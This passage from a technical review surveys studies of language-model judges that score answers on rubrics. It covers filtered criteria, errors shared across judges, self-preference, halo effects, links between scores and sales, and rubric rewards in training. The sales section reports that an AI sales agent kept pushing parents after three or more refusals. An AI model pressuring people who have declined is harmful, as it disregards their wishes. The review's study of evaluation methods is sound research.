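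Such filtering can still be useful, since unreliable criteria add noise to a score, but the rubric then covers less. In two sets of financial research tasks, the strictest filter kept 286 of 624 criteria in one and 81 of 195 in the other. Chen, Sun and colleagues don't report how many it kept for the legal tasks. If lawyers care about a quality that is hard to judge, such as the depth of an argument, the filter may remove the criteria that matter most to them. The higher kappa measures agreement on single criteria, so it doesn't show that the shorter rubric is better at picking the stronger piece of legal work.

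In the legal data, agreement among judges also only weakly predicted agreement with people, with a correlation of 0.127 across criteria. The correlations were 0.589 and 0.558 on the financial tasks, but a language model had supplied the "correct" labels there, so they measure how well agreement among judges predicts agreement with another model, not with people. The judges also shared a bias toward answering yes, which the filter did not remove. They answered yes to 56% to 63% of the legal items, while people answered yes to 47%.

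Another possible difference is that human verdicts helped choose the criteria in *CalibratedRubric*. The paper describes its filter as needing no human labels, but a later experiment uses a five-member panel of people and models on the same legal data, and the filter may have used that panel too.

Nobody has yet compared rewriting criteria with dropping them, on the same criteria and with the same judges. As a middle course, *Agreement Without Alignment* recommends finding ambiguous clauses from the judges' disagreements, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to annotators to decide what each clause should mean.

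### The same errors from different companies' models

The cost comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch was part of a larger study of whether different kinds of judges make different mistakes. It used nine samples of outputs from seven human-labeled benchmarks, with 5,003 output-criterion pairs in total. Every judge received the same criterion texts.

The study compared the three language models from the cost comparison with two "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Because the two kinds of model work so differently, one might expect them to make different errors.

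Seven of the samples have mostly graded criteria. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The table gives average quadratic weighted kappas for Jev and the three language models. The last column shows how well a single human rater agreed with the average of the others:

| Sample | Judges with each other | Judges with labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
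| Essays by learners of English (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Topical-Chat replies | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| PersonaChat replies | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges also made the same specific errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven samples, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

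Some repetition would happen by chance, especially if all the judges are strict. The study estimated this chance rate at 50.3% by measuring how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other outputs with the same criterion and human label. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an estimated 47.9% by chance. Using a more expensive model from each company lowered the figures only to 94.8% and 79.8%.

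### What else could explain the shared errors

When several judges differ from the human label in the same way, they have made an error only if the label is right. Rao and Callison-Burch discuss several explanations and conclude that their data can't distinguish between them.

**Noisy labels.** If half of the variation in the labels is random noise, even a perfect judge can correlate with them at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, while two perfect judges correlate with each other at 1. Noise could account for much of the gap in four of the samples, where the judges agreed with the labels more than a single rater agreed with the other raters. Raters also disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that came from samples with several raters. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the ELLIPSE essays, where the raters agreed with one another far more than the judges agreed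 with the labels.

**Shared strictness.** On six of the seven samples, Jev and all three language models gave lower average scores than people did. On ELLIPSE, 36.3% of the human scores were at levels 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of the scores from Jev or any of the language models. Part of that gap comes from rounding, since 46.8% of the human scores were averages halfway between two levels, and the study rounded them up.

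**Unstated rating conventions.** The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges received criterion texts that Rao and Callison-Burch had adapted. The ELLIPSE grammar scale, for example, describes level 5 as native-like. A judge may apply this literally, whereas raters who have read many learners' essays may give a 5 to an essay with a few small errors. If so, the judges are consistently applying a written criterion that differs slightly from the one the raters used.

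The Decider is an exception that this account doesn't explain. In one of its scoring modes, it matched 51.0% of the ELLIPSE labels from the same texts, close to the human raters' 51.4%. The three language models matched between 14% and 30%.

Models trained on similar data may learn similar habits, such as rarely giving top marks. For example, the Decider's training code labels artificial examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is related to the judge GPT-5.6 Luna. The training data for Jev and the language models are not public.

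Rao and Callison-Burch propose experiments that could separate some of these explanations. One is to give untrained people the same criterion texts as the judges. If they also give scores that are too low, the texts probably lack something that the original raters knew. Another is to show the judges a sample essay for each level.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Some errors differ from judge to judge. For example, a judge can be more lenient with its own answers than with those of other models, and Pombal and colleagues found this leniency even when each criterion has an objectively correct yes/no verdict.

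They first looked only at criteria that an output fails according to a program, and measured how often the judge wrongly marks them as met. If $O(J,G)$ is this error rate when judge $J$ assesses outputs by model $G$, the self-preference ratio is

$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with its own outputs as with those of other companies' models. Because the ratio compares error rates, a judge that is lenient with all models doesn't look biased towards itself.

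The team tested 12 models. On IFEval, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.3, and only two were significantly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was whether the code passes a particular test, and most judges had ratios significantly above 1, including 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 but was still the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio.

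The failures of a strong programmer are also harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. In the three groups hardest to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15, so difficulty seems to explain only part of the effect.

No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the standard was the majority verdict of five large models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. A bias of that size could change the order of closely matched models on a leaderboard. Some judges showed no such bias, and both Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than those of other companies' models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria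 about accuracy.

### Whether several judges together do better

Taking a majority vote among judges from different companies should reduce self-preference, because only one of them wrote the answer. Pombal and colleagues tested this with five judges on LiveCodeBench. The last column gives the same ratio for the joint verdict on that model's outputs:

| Model whose outputs are judged | Judging itself | Five judges voting |
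|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

The ratio fell significantly for four of the five. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, none of the changes was significant.

Pombal and colleagues attribute the 4.18 that remains for GPT-5 after the vote to self-preference. But GPT-5 cast only one of the five votes, so much of the remainder may instead reflect how hard GPT-5's failures are to detect.

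A vote can't remove errors that the judges share. All 12 models failed some of the same LiveCodeBench tests, so the correct verdict on those tests was "no" for every output. The judges' alpha on these items was 0.154. It would have been close to 0 if their errors had been independent, so to some extent they wrongly passed the same programs.

Results for accuracy are less encouraging. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority verdict of three judges matched the experts' overall preference in 69.2% of 100 cases, while GPT-5 alone matched it in 75.3%. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judges' combined verdicts were never significantly more accurate than those of the most accurate single judge.

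Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three strong models was only slightly more consistent than its best member. The panel's verdicts changed on 24.5% of similar pairs, compared with 25.0% for that member. Having copies of one model debate before judging usually made verdicts less consistent. For Qwen3-4B, the share of changed verdicts on similar pairs rose from 38.6% to 65.1%.

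## What separate scores tell that a single verdict does not

A judge that scores an answer on ten criteria may not give a developer ten separate pieces of information. If one overall impression determines all ten scores, an extreme case of the halo effect, the developer learns no more from them than from a single score. Separate scores also add less information when the criteria overlap, or when most answers tie on a criterion, as in JudgmentBench.

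The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in human ratings in 1920. Correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect. Good writers tend to be good at both grammar and organisation, so even a perfect judge's scores for the two would be correlated.

### How to test for a halo effect

The test is to remove what the overall score explains and check whether the rest of the judge's criterion scores still match people's. In this invented example, people and two judges score four answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity and brevity, in that order:

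| Answer | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Answers A and B both total 9, but A is accurate but long-winded and B is brief but wrong. Both judges' totals match the human totals exactly. For each answer, Judge 2 gives the same score on every criterion, yet its accuracy scores correlate at 0.71 with the human ones because C is good and D is bad on every criterion.

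Subtracting each answer's average from its scores shows how the judges differ. For answer A, the human scores become +2, 0 and −2. Judge 1's scores become +1, 0 and −1, the same pattern as the human scores but half as large. Judge 2's scores all become zero.

With real data, the usual tool is a partial correlation. If $r_{jh}$ is the correlation between the judge's and people's scores on one criterion, and $r_{jo}$ and $r_{ho}$ are the correlations of each with the overall score, then the correlation that remains is

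$$r_{jh\cdot o} = \frac{r_{jh} - r_{jo}\,r_{ho}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{jo}^2)(1-r_{ho}^2)}}$$

A judge's scores for organisation can correlate with people's only because both sets of scores correlate with overall quality. If the two sets correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.9 with overall quality, their correlation after controlling for overall quality is about −0.05. The scores are then no evidence that the judge can assess organisation separately from overall quality.

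### An audit of essay raters

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance, then measured halo in 12 judges from four companies. The judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies.

A statistical model first predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The difference between the actual and predicted score is the residual. If $e_{jc}$ stands for judge $j$'s residuals on competency $c$ across all essays, the judge's halo is the average correlation over the ten pairs of competencies:

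$$h_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c<d} \text{corr}(e_{jc},\, e_{jd})$$

The mean halo across the 12 judges was 0.264, but it varied widely: it was 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The correlations between the raw scores were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, partly because good essays tend to be good in several ways.

The planned comparison with people used trained raters of English school essays. The raters' halo was 0.00 to 0.07 on one assignment and 0.26 on another, and 0.148 when pooled. The language-model judges' mean halo was 0.116 higher than the pooled value, just over the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set.

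However, this compared judges and people on different essays, in different languages and with different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| Assignment | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

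Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved because this second comparison was not in the original plan and the measure is sensitive to how the model estimates essay quality. The human raters' values on these assignments ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model used only the human scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also used the judges' scores.

A likely reason is that 11 of the 13 raters in the second comparison were language models, so the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflected the models' opinion. A person who had a higher opinion of an essay than the models did would have positive residuals on every trait, which would count as halo. The comparison may therefore overstate human halo.

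When six low-priced judges scored each competency of 125 essays in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This drop doesn't prove the scores became more informative, because separate calls introduce independent random errors, which also lower the correlation between scores.

### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) tested whether a judge's scores differ from one criterion to another in the same way as human raters' scores. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, that trained raters had scored overall and on ten aspects of writing. They combined the scores of the 12 most consistent of the 80 raters into a reference.

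They first asked whether a judge needs a separate question for each aspect. The table shows rank correlations with the reference for three of the aspects. In each pair of columns, the first figure comes from asking about that aspect and the second from asking only for an overall score:

| Rater | Complexity: asked directly | Overall score | Logicality: asked directly | Overall score | Willingness to communicate: asked directly | Overall score |
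|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| One human rater | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score matched the human scores for complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate better than its separate scores for each aspect did. For the other two models, asking about each aspect separately slightly improved the match on complexity and logicality but worsened it on willingness to communicate.

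The reference scores partly explain this result. The overall score correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the scores for these three aspects, so a dedicated question about each aspect could add very little. The raters also scored each essay overall before they scored the aspects, which may have caused a halo effect in the human scores.

Bannò and colleagues therefore propose comparing each writer's aspects with one another. They convert the scores for each aspect to a common scale, so that $z_i$ shows how far an essay is above or below average on aspect $i$. If $\mu$ is the essay's average over all ten aspects, then

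$$\Delta_i = \mu - z_i$$

is large when aspect $i$ is weak for that writer. An aspect counts as a weakness if $\Delta_i$ is at least one standard deviation above zero, and as a strength if it is at least one below. A poor writer can therefore have strengths, and a judge that gives every aspect the same score can't find any.

The next table shows how well each rater found the strengths and weaknesses in the reference, averaged over the ten aspects. The measure is $F_{0.5}$, which combines the share of flagged aspects that are right with the share of true cases found. It gives more weight to being right, because false feedback misleads a student. A rater that flagged everything would score about 12 out of 100.

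| Rater | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

The models' separate scores therefore contain some information that an overall score lacks, about as much as one trained person's scores do. Two human raters combined beat every model on average. Performance also depended heavily on the aspect. GPT-4.1 scored 74.1 for finding strengths in complexity, compared with 41.6 for one person, but only 16.4 for finding weaknesses in willingness to communicate.

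These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Bannò and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best result for each aspect on the same 140 essays, and each human rater had contributed to the reference.

### Changing one quality and watching the other scores

Correlations can't show whether a flaw in one quality lowers the scores for others. An experiment can, by damaging one quality on purpose. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, such as adding spelling mistakes or deleting a sentence. Human annotators checked on a sample which criteria each edit should affect. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 then took off for four criteria:

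| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | No contradictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A false fact lowered the grammar score three quarters as much as it lowered the score for contradictions, even though the grammar was fine. Deleting a sentence hardly changed the informativeness score, the only one in the table that should have fallen.

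GPT-4 detected more of the intended flaws than GPT-3.5 did, but it also lowered scores on more of the unrelated criteria. Telling the judges to consider only the given criterion led to small, unstable improvements. The same pattern appeared even when the criterion was left blank, which suggests that the judges applied a default standard of quality that the wording barely changed.

Those judges are long out of date, but *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), which tested newer ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, still found a tendency to give similar scores across criteria when an answer was objectively weaker on some of them.

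By contrast, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did. It calculated Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of criteria, treating a judge's scores on the two as if they came from two raters. The average was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, so each judge's scores on one criterion agreed little with its scores on another.

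But Gemma 3 and the experts grouped the criteria differently. For coherence and fluency, alpha was 0.53 in Gemma 3's scores and −0.17 in the experts'. For factual consistency and fluency, it was −0.42 in Gemma 3's scores and 0.43 in the experts'. A judge's scores therefore need to differ across criteria in ways that match real differences.

A low alpha doesn't always mean that a judge distinguishes between two criteria. If a judge always scores fluency two points above consistency, alpha is low because the numbers differ, but the two scores carry the same information.

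### Whether the criteria explain the judge's choice

Developers may also read criterion scores as the reasons for a judge's overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the scores explain the verdict in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same call.

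The team predicted each overall verdict $o_i$ from the five criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The weights $\beta_j$ are whatever fits the judge's verdicts best, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the criteria don't explain. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The table shows the share of variation in the overall verdicts that remained unexplained:

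| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For the last of these judges, the criterion scores explain almost nothing about why one answer won. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, but some of it may be random variation. The prompt also told judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject at hand, so a judge could properly give correctness more weight in maths than in creative writing. A regression with one set of weights for all questions would leave that difference unexplained.

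Criterion scores can fully explain a judge's overall verdict and still be useless. This would happen if the judge copied its verdict onto all five criteria.

Feuer and colleagues also found signs of this problem, since the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Conciseness correlated less with the other criteria, but it had little influence on the overall verdict. Scoring the criteria in separate calls changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models much the same.

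### Whether separate scores track real outcomes

All the tests so far check scores against human ratings or the judge's own verdicts. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks them against sales instead. The conversations come from a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell a paid service to parents seeking a partner for their adult child. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations led by human consultants on seven criteria, and the platform's records showed that 25 of them had ended in a purchase.

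| Score | Rank correlation with a purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on and when to pause) | 0.35 |
| Four other criteria | 0.14–0.18 |
| Remembering what the parent said earlier | 0.02 |
| All seven, equal weights | 0.23 |
| All seven, more weight on pacing and none on memory | 0.35 |

Only the first two criteria had a statistically significant association with sales after the team corrected for testing seven. This was hard to see in an equal-weight total, which mixed those two with criteria that hardly mattered. The team had designed the better weights after a pilot with 14 other conversations, but it also compared six sets of weights on the 60 conversations and highlighted the best set. When it chose weights on three quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, the average correlation was 0.29, against 0.18 for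 equal weights. Each test had only 15 conversations, so that difference is very uncertain.

In the pilot, similar overall scores hid different strengths and weaknesses. An AI sales agent averaged 2.62 out of 5 and human consultants averaged 2.47. The AI agent was better at remembering (3.70 against 2.60) but worse at pacing (1.60 against 2.40). In most of its ten conversations it kept pushing after at least three refusals, and none of the ten led to a sale. However, the human conversations came from completed sales, so the pilot can't show that pacing caused the difference in sales.

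Even the larger study shows only that scores were associated with sales, not that they can predict them. The judge read conversations whose outcome was already settled, and a parent who was keen to buy may have made the consultant's pacing look good. The team also drew the conversations that led to sales and those that didn't from different pools, with different minimum lengths. It did not ask the judge for a single overall verdict, which might have tracked sales just as well as the best criteria did.

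### Using failed criteria to improve answers

A low score on one criterion shows a developer what to change. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the pacing results to revise the AI agent's prompt, adding rules for recognising a refusal and limits on how many messages it could send at each stage of the sale. In the version they approved for use, the pacing score rose from 2.56 to 2.70, and the weighted total rose by 0.27 points to 2.91. They did not test whether the agent sold more with the new prompt, so these gains show only that it did better on the rubric that guided the revision.

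Knowing which criterion an answer failed is useful only if the criterion describes something that matters. In the HealthBench experiment by Skalnes and colleagues, revising answers to satisfy a generated rubric fixed, at best, a net 11% of the answers' failures on the physicians' criteria, which were an independent and harder test.

### What training on criterion scores shows

Developers also use verdicts on individual criteria as rewards in training. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Viswanathan and colleagues as evidence that checklists consistently do better than conventional reward models. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, applies the same idea with rubrics.

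The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In the training experiment by Jia and colleagues, the full pairwise system beat a conventional reward model by 2.9 points, but beat a judge that scored single answers using the same principles by only 1.9. That judge's one-point lead over the reward model can't be credited to the criteria alone, because the kind of model that gave the reward also changed.

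A gain from training also says little about the accuracy of single verdicts. Suppose a judge is right about a criterion with probability $p$, whether or not an answer meets it. The average reward for meeting the criterion is then $p$, and for failing it $1-p$, a difference of

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

If a judge is 70% accurate on a criterion, whether or not an answer meets it, the judge passes 70% of the answers that meet the criterion and 30% of those that don't, a difference of 0.4. Random errors average out over thousands of examples, so that difference is enough to teach a model to meet the criterion, even though any single verdict is unreliable. Systematic errors don't average out, so if the judge gives extra credit for length, training will make the answers longer.

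A gain from using separate scores also does not show that they contain more information than one score would. Training usually adds the verdicts up, so two answers with equal totals earn the same reward even if each meets the criteria the other fails. A fairer test would have the same judge read the same rubric and return either separate verdicts or one overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a comparison of this kind on medical questions, in which the single score did better. It recovered nearly 40% of the loss that training on summed verdicts had caused on the physicians' agreed criteria.
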